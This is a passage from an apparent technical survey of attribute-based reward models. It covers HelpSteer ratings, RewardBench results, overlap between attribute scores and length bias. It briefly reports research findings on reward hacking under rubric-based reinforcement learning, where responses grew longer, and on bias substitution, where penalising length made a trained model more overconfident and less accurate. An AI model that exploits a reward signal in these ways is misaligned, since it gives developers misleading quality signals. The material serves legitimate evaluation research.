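Increasing s reduces the penalty for errors but raises the first term, so the loss is lowest when s matches the typical size of the errors. For ratings of 0, 4 and 4, the best values are a mean of 2.67 and an s of 1.89. The large s shows that the ratings vary, but a bell curve has only one peak, which here falls between the ratings of 0 and 4.

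Dorka's scorer can represent both. It predicts 19 quantiles for each attribute, from 0.05 to 0.95. The 0.05 quantile is the value that 5% of ratings should fall below. For a quantile τ, the loss depends on the direction of the error:

- if the rating is above the prediction, loss = τ × (rating − prediction)
- if the rating is below the prediction, loss = (1 − τ) × (prediction − rating)

At τ = 0.05, the loss penalises predicting too high 19 times as heavily as predicting too low by the same amount, which pushes the prediction towards the bottom of the range. If three raters give 0, 4 and 4, the best predictions are 0 for the six quantiles up to 0.30 and 4 for the other 13. The output then shows two groups of raters and roughly how large each is.

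Dorka trained the scorer on 19 attributes from eight datasets, including HelpSteer. He kept the language model fixed and fitted separate layers for each attribute, so a response with no label for an attribute was not used to train that attribute's layers. Some of the labels came from GPT-4, so not all of the scorer's outputs are predictions of human ratings.

A scorer can also keep a separate probability for each rating, as SteerLM's did, but use a loss that reflects the ratings' order. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) trains on pairs of responses, raising the probability that a rating drawn for the chosen response is higher than one drawn for the rejected response. Suppose the chosen response has a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 2, while the rejected one has equal chances of a 3 and a 1. The chosen response's rating is then higher 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5,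 or 80%, of the time. Labels of good, normal or bad help tie the ratings to absolute quality.

The paper interprets a wide spread of predicted ratings as uncertainty and several peaks as disagreement between annotators. This interpretation needs some caution because the training loss pushes chosen responses towards the top of the scale and rejected ones towards the bottom. The comparison between responses does not require the predicted probabilities to match how often people give each rating.

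*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) uses ordinal regression to handle graded choices, such as "slightly better" and "much better". The model calculates one number for the difference between two responses, and learned thresholds divide the number line into levels, so the steps between levels can differ in size. The same technique could apply to ratings of single responses, where squared error treats the step from 0 to 1 as equal to the step from 3 to 4.

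### What the predicted spread measures

A wide spread can mean that people disagree about a response or that the scorer has too little information to predict their ratings. The two are hard to separate when each response has only one label, as in HelpSteer. The scorer then has to learn the spread by comparing similar responses, whose ratings may differ because the raters had different tastes or because one response contained an error that the scorer missed. HelpSteer2 has several ratings per response, but averaging them removes the disagreement before training begins.

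Lou and colleagues estimated the scorer's own uncertainty by training several models and measuring how far their predictions differed. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares methods that express this uncertainty as upper and lower bounds on a score. But models trained on the same data can make the same mistake, so a prediction can be wrong even when they agree closely.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, tested a learned spread of ratings against repeated human ratings. Their scorer starts from random numbers and refines them in ten steps into a set of attribute ratings. Repeating this 32 times gives 32 sets of ratings, which can form any pattern, including two separate groups. The researchers compared these with individual ratings from the HelpSteer2-Disagreements dataset by measuring how far the predicted ratings would have to move, on average, to match the human ones. For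 helpfulness, the distance was 0.80 points, compared with 1.03 points both for a single predicted value and for a baseline that gave every response the same overall distribution of ratings.

The scorer had therefore learned something about which responses divide people, even though it trained on one set of labels per response. The evidence is weaker for correctness, where the baseline was slightly closer to the human ratings on two of the three measures. Separate groups in the scorer's samples were also an unreliable sign of disagreement. Its helpfulness samples formed separate groups for 63.2% of the responses that people rated both low and high, but also for 37.6% of those whose ratings differed by no more than a point.

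Even an imperfect measure of spread can show when to distrust a score. When the researchers set aside the 30% of helpfulness comparisons with the most uncertain outcomes, accuracy on the rest rose from 80.8% to 88.1%. A developer could send the uncertain cases to human raters. Using the spread to choose a response helped much less. Subtracting 0.4 standard deviations from each response's mean score, which favours responses with a narrower spread, improved best-of-n results by less than 0.4 percentage points in every test.

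## How accurately the predictions match human judgement

Researchers test an attribute scorer by comparing its predictions with held-out judgements, which are human judgements it did not train on. They use three main measures, and a scorer can do well on one and badly on another.

### Three measures of accuracy

Average squared error, the loss that regression scorers train on, measures how far the predictions are from the ratings. Correlation shows whether high predictions go with high ratings, regardless of differences in scale and level. Pair accuracy is the share of pairs, usually two responses to the same prompt, in which the scorer gives the higher score to the response that people preferred. Guessing would be right half the time.

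In this invented example, three scorers each rate two responses to two prompts:

| | Human rating | Scorer A | Scorer B | Scorer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1, first response | 4 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Prompt 1, second response | 3 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Prompt 2, first response | 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Prompt 2, second response | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Average squared error | | 1 | 9 | 4 |
| Correlation | | 0.8 | −0.8 | 1.0 |
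| Pairs in the right order | | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

Scorer A has the smallest error but puts both pairs in the wrong order. It would be useless for best-of-n, though it could help a developer filter a dataset. Scorer B puts both pairs in the right order but has a larger error, which pairwise training does not prevent. Scorer C ranks every response correctly but scores 2 points too high, so a developer who kept every response scoring 3 or more would keep one that people rated 1.

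Squared error also depends on how much the ratings vary. In HelpSteer2, a scorer that gave every response the average rating would have an error of about 1.61 for helpfulness and 0.42 for coherence. An error of 0.42 would therefore be excellent for helpfulness but no better than always predicting the average for coherence. Correlation avoids this problem, although disagreement between raters limits how high it can be.

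### When a good correlation hides poor choices

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measured how far an overall correlation can mislead. It used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, with four responses to each from Llama models. GPT-5 scored each response from 0 to 100, and the paper compared these scores with a quality score already stored with each response.

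Across all the responses, GPT-5's scores correlated with the reference at 0.47. The correlation fell to 0.27 after Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average from both sets of scores, which leaves only the differences between responses to the same prompt. In the example above, the same subtraction changes Scorer A's correlation from 0.8 to −1. Differences between prompts made up 81% of the variation in the reference scores and 74% in GPT-5's. Much of the overall correlation therefore came from agreement about which prompts had good responses, which doesn't help in choosing among four responses to one prompt.

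Landesberg measured the practical result as recovery:

recovery = (average quality of the judge's picks − average quality of random picks) / (average quality of the best responses − average quality of random picks)

Recovery is 0% if the judge does no better than chance and 100% if it always picks the best response. GPT-5 reached 21.0% and picked the best of the four responses for 31.6% of prompts, compared with about 25% for a random choice.

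Ties were a large part of the problem. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave both responses the same score in about two-thirds of pairs. When it compared two responses directly instead of scoring them separately, recovery on a set of 7,000 pairs rose from 21.1% to 61.2%, so it could often identify the better response even when its scores were equal. But in a stricter test with four responses per prompt, direct comparison did worse than separate scoring.

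The choice of test responses can also inflate the figures. Landesberg initially left out one deliberately unhelpful response for each prompt. Adding these to the test raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, although GPT-5 was no better at separating responses of similar quality.

These results may not fully apply to attribute scorers, because GPT-5 had no training on the reference scores and a scorer that calculates a decimal number for each response will rarely produce ties. The effect of differences between prompts is more general, since it follows from how correlation works. Its size depends on the data and may be smaller in HelpSteer2, where Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that average helpfulness hardly varied between prompts.

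### RewardBench and the effect of better ratings

The best-known test of reward models measures only pair accuracy. *RewardBench* (2024) introduced a collection of prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response, and a model passes an item if it scores the chosen response higher. The main collection has 2,985 items in four categories, and the overall score is the average of the four:

- Chat compares good responses with bad ones in ordinary conversation.
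- Chat-Hard asks for finer distinctions, such as between a good response and a great one.
- Safety compares refusing an unsafe request with complying.
- Reasoning compares correct and incorrect answers in maths and code.

In 2024, Wang and colleagues used RewardBench to compare training datasets for *HelpSteer2*. They trained the same base model, Llama 3 70B, on each:

| Training data | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
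|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 66.1 | 93.3 | 59.7 | 56.8 | 54.9 |
| Open Assistant | 79.1 | 91.3 | 59.2 | 76.0 | 89.9 |
| HelpSteer2 | 88.8 | 91.3 | 80.3 | 92.8 | 90.7 |

All three scorers did well on Chat. The scorer trained on HelpSteer was close to guessing on Safety and Reasoning, although its dataset had more rated responses than HelpSteer2. Replacing the 70B base model with a 340B one raised the HelpSteer2 score by 3.2 points, to 92.0. Better data therefore mattered far more than a larger model in these tests.

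Wang and colleagues attribute much of HelpSteer2's advantage to the quality of its ratings, which they measured mainly by agreement between annotators. Their comparison can't separate the effect of rating quality from the effects of other changes. The two datasets used different prompts, and a single model wrote every response in HelpSteer, while those in HelpSteer2 came from several generations of models and some human writers.

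RewardBench also has an optional fifth category, made up of test sets from earlier preference datasets. The three scorers did almost equally well on it, with 67.7 for HelpSteer, 66.7 for Open Assistant and 66.5 for HelpSteer2. Either the improvement didn't extend to those older judgements, or the judgements were too inconsistent for it to show.

### Regression compared with pairwise training

Until *HelpSteer2-Preference* was published in October 2024, no public dataset had both ratings and choices for the same responses, so there was no fair way to compare which produced a more accurate reward model. Wang and colleagues collected choices between responses that HelpSteer2's annotators had already rated, then trained versions of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on each kind of data.

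The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss ignores how strong each preference was, so the researchers tried two alternatives that use its strength, m: 1 for slightly better, 2 for better and 3 for much better. If d is the score of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, the three losses are:

- ordinary loss = −log σ(d)
- margin loss = −log σ(d − m)
- scaled loss = −m × log σ(d)

The margin loss pushes the model to put a wider gap between the scores of two responses when the preference is strong. The scaled loss counts a strong preference up to three times as much as a slight one, without setting a target for the gap. If the chosen response scores 2 points higher and annotators thought it much better, the ordinary loss is about 0.13, the margin loss 1.31 and the scaled loss 0.38.

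| Training method | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, helpfulness only | 93.0 | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Regression, five attributes | 92.4 | 95.0 | 85.5 | 94.0 | 95.1 |
| Pairwise, ordinary loss | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Pairwise, margin loss | 91.5 | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Pairwise, scaled loss | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
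| Pairwise, scaled loss, starting from the helpfulness regression | 93.7 | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |

The best regression model scored 93.0 and the best pairwise model trained from scratch scored 92.7. Wang and colleagues concluded that the choice between ratings and comparisons matters little, as long as training uses all the information the annotators gave. The model that predicted five attributes scored 0.6 points lower overall than the one that predicted a single attribute, but slightly higher on Chat-Hard.

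Training first with regression and then on pairwise comparisons with the scaled loss gave the highest score in the table. The researchers suggest that the two sets of judgements contain complementary information. Starting from the regression model also raised the scores for the other two losses, to 92.7 for the ordinary loss and 93.0 for the margin loss, but neither beat regression alone. The researchers then pushed the best model's parameters further in the direction that pairwise training had moved them. This raised its score to 94.1, then the highest of more than 140 models on RewardBench. They tried nearly 30 step sizes, so part of the final 0.4-point gain may come from choosing the best result among them.

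Most of these differences are small. With 2,985 items, chance in the selection of items alone can move a score near 93 by roughly half a point either way. The result is good evidence that the two methods are about equally accurate, but weak evidence for the exact order of the top few.

Two years later, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski compared the methods on much smaller models, using pairs of HelpSteer responses with different human ratings. At 1.7 billion parameters, regression ordered 68.1% of pairs correctly and ordinary pairwise training ordered 66.8%, a difference well within the variation between training runs. At 0.6 billion parameters, regression led more clearly, 69.1% to 63.2%. These figures are far below the RewardBench scores partly because each HelpSteer label is one person's opinion.

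Wang and colleagues got worse results when they used annotators' explanations to train models to read two responses together and write out the reasons for preferring one. The best of these models scored 88.1, while a version that only named the preferred response scored 90.0.

The two methods still produce very different scores. The regression model's predictions usually stay within the 0 to 4 range of the ratings, and a 4 still means perfectly helpful. The best pairwise model's scores on RewardBench ran from −33.5 to about 2.7, so squared error is meaningless for that model.

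### Whose judgement a benchmark measures

Pair accuracy shows how often a model agrees with whoever decided which response was better, and that isn't always a person. Wang and colleagues noticed this when they compared their best model with Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a rival pairwise model. Their model was slightly ahead overall, at 94.1 to 93.8, but well behind on Chat-Hard, at 85.7 to 91.4. They split Chat-Hard into its six parts and checked who had set the labels:

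| Part of Chat-Hard | Labels from | NVIDIA model | Skywork model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, manual | People | 76.1 | 78.3 | 2.2 |
| LLMBar, neighbour | People | 88.8 | 89.6 | 0.8 |
| LLMBar, natural | People | 95.0 | 96.0 | 1.0 |
| LLMBar, GPTInst | GPT-4 | 87.0 | 97.8 | 10.8 |
| LLMBar, GPTOut | GPT-4 | 72.3 | 91.5 | 19.2 |
| MT-Bench, hard | GPT-4 | 75.7 | 86.5 | 10.8 |

NVIDIA's model scored within 2.2 points of Skywork's on tests labelled by people, but 10.8 to 19.2 points below it on tests labelled by GPT-4. Skywork's training data included comparisons judged by GPT-4, so its model may have learned GPT-4's preferences in addition to people's. The creators of both source datasets had warned that tests labelled by GPT-4 tend to favour models trained on its judgements.

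This explanation is plausible, but the parts also contain different kinds of responses, and a weakness on one kind could produce the same pattern. Asking people to relabel the GPT-4 parts would settle the question, since the gap should shrink if the labels caused it.

### RewardBench 2

By 2025, the leading models were scoring so high on RewardBench that it no longer separated them well. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder test with 1,865 prompts, most of them from real conversations and not previously released. In five of its six categories, the model must give the one correct response a higher score than three incorrect ones, so guessing is right 25% of the time. Leading models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original.

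The sixth category, Ties, contains questions with many right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A model does well if it scores every right answer above every wrong one and gives the right answers similar scores.

Two attribute scorers were among the 21 leading models. One was an 8-billion-parameter version of the Uncertainty-aware Reward Model from Lou and colleagues, and the other was a 27-billion-parameter version of Dorka's quantile scorer. The table sets them beside pairwise models from Skywork:

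| Model | Type | Overall | Factuality | Precise instructions | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lou and colleagues, 8B | Attribute | 73.9 | 68.8 | 45.0 | 63.9 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | Pairwise | 73.1 | 69.9 | 42.5 | 62.8 |
| Dorka, 27B | Attribute | 76.7 | 78.5 | 37.2 | 70.0 |
| Skywork, Gemma 27B | Pairwise | 75.8 | 73.7 | 40.3 | 70.5 |
| Skywork V2, Llama 8B | Pairwise | 84.1 | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 |

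The attribute scorers did about as well as older pairwise models of the same size, but a newer 8B pairwise model scored much higher than any other model in the table. All of them scored lowest on precise instructions, such as a request to answer without using the letter "u". The 21 models include no NVIDIA scorer, so these results don't directly test whether HelpSteer2's success on the first RewardBench carries over.

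RewardBench 2 measures correctness more than human opinion. Programs checked whether responses followed precise instructions, and two language models had to agree on which responses were factually accurate. A scorer that correctly predicted high human ratings for a convincing error would therefore do worse on the benchmark.

A high RewardBench 2 score is a useful guide to how well a reward model will perform in best-of-n. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 responses on a range of tasks, and their performance correlated with their scores at 0.87. The score is a much weaker guide to results in reinforcement learning. Nine reward models with scores from about 50 to 69 all raised a language model's average result from 54.1 to around 60. Three others, with scores from 69 to 73, raised it only to between 54.5 and 56.4. These three had started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct,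 while the language model being trained was Tulu 3 8B, which has the same base model but different later training. An earlier study, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), found a negative correlation between the top models' scores on the original RewardBench and their results when used in training.

### Accuracy on individual attributes

None of these benchmarks tests whether a predicted verbosity of 3 matches the rating people would give. A scorer with five outputs has to combine them into one number to choose between two responses, so its result can't be traced to a single attribute. *HelpSteer2* and *HelpSteer2-Preference* break down their RewardBench results by type of task rather than by attribute. Held-out accuracy figures for humour and creativity scores are hard to find, if they exist at all. This is a serious gap because developers use these scores to label training data.

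*EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested something close to individual attributes. GPT-4o wrote pairs of responses that differed in the values they expressed and in verbosity, reading difficulty, confidence or warmth. Four general language models and two pairwise reward models had to choose the response that suited a described user. Accuracy was above 99% when the description included only the relevant preferences, but even the best models stayed below 75% when it also included the user's other values and preferences.

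The 99% is partly due to the study's design, because the researchers had kept only conversations that GPT-4.1 judged perfectly under those conditions. The result still suggests that models can recognise an exaggerated difference in style when they are told what to look for. Without a description of the user, the models tended to prefer verbose and confident responses. Separate attribute scores could in principle reveal this preference, but the study did not include an attribute scorer.

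### Creative writing and humour

Two 2025 tests measured how well models predict people's preferences in creative writing. *EnGRICH* (2026) tests its models on all 2,480 pairs from the first, and *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reuses 263 pairs from the second. Their results look contradictory at first.

In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) paired stories that people had written for the same prompt on a Reddit forum, and treated the story with more upvotes as preferred. They used only pairs with a clear difference in votes and a winner that was posted later, so the winner hadn't had more time to collect votes. They also balanced the pairs for length, since 65% of the winners had been longer.

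A pairwise model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 43,827 similar pairs, predicted the winner 78% of the time. The best general language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was right 73% of the time without special training. Careful selection of the training pairs mattered as much as the amount of data. A small model trained on over a million pairs, without balancing them for length, reached only 70% and was strongly biased toward the longer story.

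Votes on a forum may reflect more than the quality of the writing, so Fein and colleagues had OpenAI models write new stories and asked 46 people to compare those their reward model ranked best and worst. People tended to prefer the stories ranked best, although the best and worst of many stories should be fairly easy to tell apart.

*Beyond Correctness* (2025) reports much weaker results on WritingPreferenceBench. The test has 1,800 pairs of AI-written responses in English and Chinese, which trained annotators rated from 0 to 3 for creative quality. It excludes responses with factual or serious grammatical errors. Four reward models that output a single score averaged 52.7% accuracy, and general language models averaged 53.9%, both close to the 50% expected from guessing.

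Humour was one of the eight genres, so this test gives some of the few available figures on how well reward models predict which of two humorous texts people prefer:

| Model | Output | Humour, English | All genres, English | Humour, Chinese | All genres, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Mistral-7B | Score | 64.9 | 62.6 | 54.1 | 55.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | Score | 52.2 | 53.1 | 50.5 | 52.0 |
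| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Reasoning, then choice | 54.4 | 56.8 | 45.0 | 50.3 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Reasoning, then choice | 59.0 | 62.5 | 66.7 | 62.6 |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Reasoning, then choice | 72.9 | 81.8 | 67.9 | 73.3 |

The table omits two other models that output scores. Their English results are identical in seven of the eight genres, which suggests a copying error, and one is a reward model for maths, which is unlikely to judge jokes well.

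*Beyond Correctness* argues that a model may need to reason in words before it can judge creative work, but the evidence is thin. Its headline figure of 81.8% comes from one model, and the three reasoning models averaged 67% in English. The reasoning models also differed from the others in their training data. LitBench made a closer comparison, in which adding written reasoning to a trained model lowered its accuracy from about 78% to 72%.

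Training data better explains the difference between the two tests. LitBench's best models were trained on tens of thousands of votes from the same forum, while the models in *Beyond Correctness* were trained mostly on other kinds of comparison. Models trained on similar judgements therefore seem to predict people's preferences in creative writing fairly well, and much better than models that weren't.

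Neither test included an attribute scorer. NVIDIA trained its humour and creativity scorers on Open Assistant messages, so a developer who wants to use them on short stories would first need to check their scores against people's ratings of short stories.

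## Whether the separate attribute scores measure separate things

When a scorer rates a response on five attributes, the scores may overlap in what they measure. How much they overlap depends first on the ratings the scorer was trained on. If two attributes rise and fall together in those ratings, their predicted scores usually will too.

### Correlations between the human ratings

Helpfulness is the closest thing to an overall verdict in the HelpSteer datasets, and the annotators' guidelines call it an "overall quality rating". Wang and colleagues report how the other attributes, and the length of the response, correlate with it:

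| | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Length in characters | 0.20 | 0.08 |

Wang and colleagues calculate that the four other attributes in HelpSteer together explain 73.0% of the variance in helpfulness. Correctness alone explains 72.7%, the square of its correlation with helpfulness, so the other three add only 0.3 percentage points. Coherence seems to correlate with helpfulness mainly because coherent responses also tend to be correct.

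Wang and colleagues suggest that correctness matters more in HelpSteer2 because nearly all of its responses are coherent, so factual accuracy separates the good ones from the bad. Averaging several ratings per response may also have raised the correlation by removing some of the noise. Wang and colleagues interpret the drop in verbosity's correlation as a sign that wordiness influenced the annotators less. It may also have dropped because HelpSteer's responses averaged only 497 characters, so extra detail was often useful, while HelpSteer2's averaged 1,493.

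The attributes fall in a similar order when ranked by how often HelpSteer2's contractors mentioned them in explaining their choices between responses. Wang and colleagues used a language model to classify these explanations. By its classification, 61.4% discussed correctness, 30.3% coherence, 23.6% verbosity and 8.0% complexity.

In Open Assistant, the correlation with quality is 0.34 for creativity and −0.10 for humour. These correlations may be low because the attributes are separate from quality or because the ratings are unreliable, and the reliability of these ratings is unknown. A correlation across all prompts can also hide opposite effects, since a joke may improve a story but spoil a business letter.

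### Nearly the same quality, or a halo effect

A correlation of 0.94 could mean that helpfulness and correctness are almost the same thing. The guidelines make this likely, because correctness includes whether the response completed the task and left out nothing necessary. A response that fails at the task loses points on both scales.

It could also come from the halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression affects the rating of each separate quality. Each HelpSteer2 contractor rated all five attributes of a response. Someone who liked the friendly but wrong answer about bread might rate it too highly for both helpfulness and correctness.

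Correcting for unreliability helps to separate the two explanations. The usual correction estimates how strongly two attributes would correlate if the ratings contained no error:

true correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

HelpSteer2's labels are averages, usually of three ratings, so the calculation needs the reliability of an average. Applying the Spearman–Brown formula to the final kappas gives about 0.92 for both attributes. The corrected correlation is then 0.943 / 0.92, or 1.03, which is impossible. The formula assumes that a rater's error on one attribute is unrelated to the same rater's error on the other, and a halo effect breaks that assumption. A fuller version includes the shared errors, with R for reliability:

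observed correlation = true correlation × √(R_A × R_B) + error correlation × √((1 − R_A) × (1 − R_B))

For helpfulness and correctness, this becomes 0.943 = 0.92 × true correlation + 0.08 × error correlation. Since neither correlation can exceed 1, the true correlation must be at least 0.94 and the error correlation at least 0.29. The same calculation for each attribute's correlation with helpfulness gives:

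| Attribute | Observed | True, if errors are unrelated | True, if errors are fully shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.94 | 1.03 (impossible) | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| Complexity | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| Verbosity | 0.06 | 0.07 | −0.08 |

Individual raters' halo effects therefore explain little of the overlap in HelpSteer2, because averaging has already removed most individual error and the two attributes still almost coincide. HelpSteer2's selection of ratings probably makes these reliabilities too high, but the true correlation would still be at least 0.93 with reliabilities of 0.83 and 0.84, the estimates for three less carefully selected raters.

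HelpSteer could be different, because each label is one person's rating. If its contractors were about as consistent as HelpSteer2's at first, with kappas near 0.47, the true correlation could be from 0.69 to 1. The rating errors would have to correlate at 0.72 or more, so a halo effect could account for much of the observed 0.85.

This calculation cannot detect a halo effect that all raters share. If neat formatting leads all raters to give higher ratings on both scales, the increase becomes part of the true scores. Researchers could test for this effect by adding a factual error to a response, changing nothing else, and checking which ratings fall.

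### How the overlap reaches the predictions

A regression scorer calculates every attribute from the same hidden state, so it can distinguish helpfulness from correctness only by learning different weights for each. It can learn these only from responses whose two labels differ. The published spreads and correlation for HelpSteer2 imply that the difference between the two labels has a standard deviation of only 0.43 points, and some of that is rater error. The labels therefore provide little signal for learning very different weights.

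The predicted scores for two attributes can be more strongly correlated than the human ratings. A scorer that cannot detect whether a claim about starch is true has to rely on signs such as a confident tone or specific detail. If it uses the same signs for both attributes, the two scores will rise and fall together, even where an informed rater would give the two attributes different ratings.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, analysed a network with one output for pairwise preferences and several for attributes. They proved that, under certain conditions, the outputs are linked:

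average attribute score ≥ c × preference score − ε

Here c and ε are constants. The main condition is that the attribute ratings and the preferences point in broadly the same direction. The researchers present the link as an advantage, because a high preference score then guarantees a minimum average across the attributes. The guarantee is weak if ε is large, and one attribute can still score badly when the others score well. The link also makes agreement between two outputs of one network weaker evidence than agreement between two separately trained models.

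Published correlations between the predicted attributes of released scorers are hard to find. The closest measurement is in *RM-Bench* (2024), which tested NVIDIA's Nemotron-4-340B-Reward on correct and incorrect responses, each in a concise and a detailed version. If the correctness and verbosity scores measured separate things, correctness would distinguish right from wrong responses at either length, and verbosity would distinguish long from short ones whether or not they were right. On a plot of the two scores, correct and incorrect responses formed separate groups only for safety prompts, and overlapped heavily in maths and code.

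*RM-Bench* concludes that the scorer has difficulty separating correctness from other factors. But the same overlap would appear if the scorer could not find the errors, whatever the length of the response. The paper does not report the correlation between the two scores, which would help distinguish these explanations.

### Length as the test case

Length is the best-studied case of one quality affecting the score for another. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang and colleagues argue that predicting verbosity explicitly lets their scorer separate it from overall quality, whereas a pairwise model might score a response higher just for being longer.

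A scorer with a separate verbosity score can still favour longer responses when it scores helpfulness, because nothing in the training loss penalises the helpfulness score for depending on length. If raters gave longer responses more credit for helpfulness, the scorer would learn to do the same. HelpSteer2's ratings protect against this better than the separate score does, because verbosity and helpfulness are almost unrelated in them.

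Length can also affect correctness scores, because by definition a correct response must have no false statements and no gaps. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates these two parts. During training against a checklist, the average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, though the paper doesn't establish that the checklist caused the growth. Longer responses met more of the criteria that asked for particular content, but length had almost no relationship with the criteria that asked for something to be absent. A correctness score that mostly reflects completeness would therefore favour longer responses, even though, as the paper points out, they make more claims that could be wrong.

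*RM-Bench* offers some support for the attribute approach. It compares accuracy when the correct response has the more elaborate style, meaning longer or with more formatting, when both responses have the same style, and when the incorrect response has the more elaborate one:

| Model | Type | Correct response more elaborate | Same style | Incorrect response more elaborate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
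| Skywork, Llama 8B | Pairwise | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| Lou and colleagues, 8B | Attribute | 84.0 | 73.2 | 53.0 |
| NVIDIA, 340B | Attribute | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 |

The pairwise model did 28 points worse when style favoured the wrong response than when the two responses were equal in style. The two attribute scorers did 20 and 15 points worse. They were therefore less biased towards elaborate responses, but still biased. The models also differ in their training data, so the separate scores may not be the reason for the smaller bias.

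Results from reinforcement learning suggest the same thing. Wang and colleagues trained a language model against a weighted sum of predicted helpfulness, correctness and coherence, leaving out verbosity. The average length of its responses barely changed, from 1,514 to 1,497 characters. *HelpSteer2-Preference* started from a different model, whose responses averaged 1,729 characters. Training against a five-attribute scorer shortened them to 1,506, while training against the best pairwise model lengthened them to 1,843, even though annotators of the pairwise data were told to prefer the shorter of two otherwise equal responses. The comparison is confounded because the two reward models had different base models and the pairwise run had an extra round of training.

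A developer can also subtract predicted verbosity from the total. Wang and colleagues searched for the attribute weights that gave the best RewardBench results, and the weight they found for verbosity was −0.4 for the 70B scorer and −0.33 for the 340B one. The other scores may have been too high for long responses, or RewardBench may favour less wordy ones. Either way, the separate verbosity score made the adjustment possible.

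### Trying to remove length from the score

In *ODIN* (2024), Chen, Zhu and colleagues tried to force the separation that a verbosity score only encourages. Their reward model had two outputs, one for quality and one for length, calculated from the same hidden state. Training made the sum of the two predict human preferences and added a second loss:

length loss = |correlation of quality score with length| − correlation of length score with length

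Training pushed the quality score's correlation with length towards 0 and the length score's towards 1. A further term kept the two sets of weights at right angles. The researchers then used only the quality score for reinforcement learning.

On held-out Open Assistant data, the quality score's correlation with length was −0.03, and its accuracy was 69.2%, only slightly below the 70.1% of an ordinary reward model. But the quality score matched people's preferences in 82.4% of pairs where they preferred the longer response and only 45.4% of pairs where they preferred the shorter one. People preferred the longer response in 66% of the pairs, so these figures imply that the quality score favored the longer response in about 73% of pairs, compared with about 78% for the ordinary model.

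The near-zero correlation covers responses to many different prompts, so scores could still rise with length among responses to the same prompt. When Chen and colleagues compared language models with similar average response lengths, eight student raters preferred those trained with ODIN to those trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty. But Zhang and colleagues later found that, on unfamiliar kinds of prompt, reinforcement learning against ODIN lowered the score from a gold reward model. They concluded that correcting for length alone was not enough.

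Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, describe a further risk. Longer responses may also be more cautious or less flattering, so penalising length can reward overconfidence or flattery instead. The researchers call this bias substitution. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by reinforcement learning against a pairwise reward model from Skywork, subtracting a penalty for each token:

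adjusted score = reward model's score − λ × tokens / 100

They compared no penalty with values of λ up to 8, and ran each setting four times:

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

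The penalty shortened responses as intended, but it also made the model more confident and less accurate. Reinforcement learning without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused the change. Lamparth and colleagues explain that the penalty discourages hedging, which takes extra words and already tends to get lower scores from reward models. Some of the accuracy loss might instead come directly from writing less. Multiple-choice accuracy did not change, so a developer who checked only that and length would have missed the problem.

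The experiment used a pairwise model, but subtracting predicted verbosity from an attribute scorer's total is the same kind of correction and could have similar side effects.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that tests on a fixed set of responses cannot rule out bias substitution, even if the true quality of every response is known. Their proof constructs four cases with the same reward model, correction and test results but different starting language models. The correction succeeds in the first case, succeeds but shifts another bias in the second, shifts a bias without improving quality in the third, and lowers quality in the fourth. To tell these cases apart, developers have to measure the length, quality, confidence and flattery of the responses that the reward model selects or the trained model writes. None of the 30 published works the researchers surveyed reported enough of these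 measurements to show that a correction had succeeded.

The problem with ODIN's near-zero correlation also appeared when they tested one published length correction. Across all prompts, the correction reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. Within individual prompts, however, four of the five reward models favoured shorter responses after the correction, and in three of those four this preference was stronger than whatever length preference the model had before.

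### Reading a profile of scores

High scores for both helpfulness and correctness should count as roughly one piece of evidence, because the human ratings they predict are nearly the same. Verbosity and complexity scores add more information because they are only weakly related to helpfulness, but they describe a response's style more than its quality.

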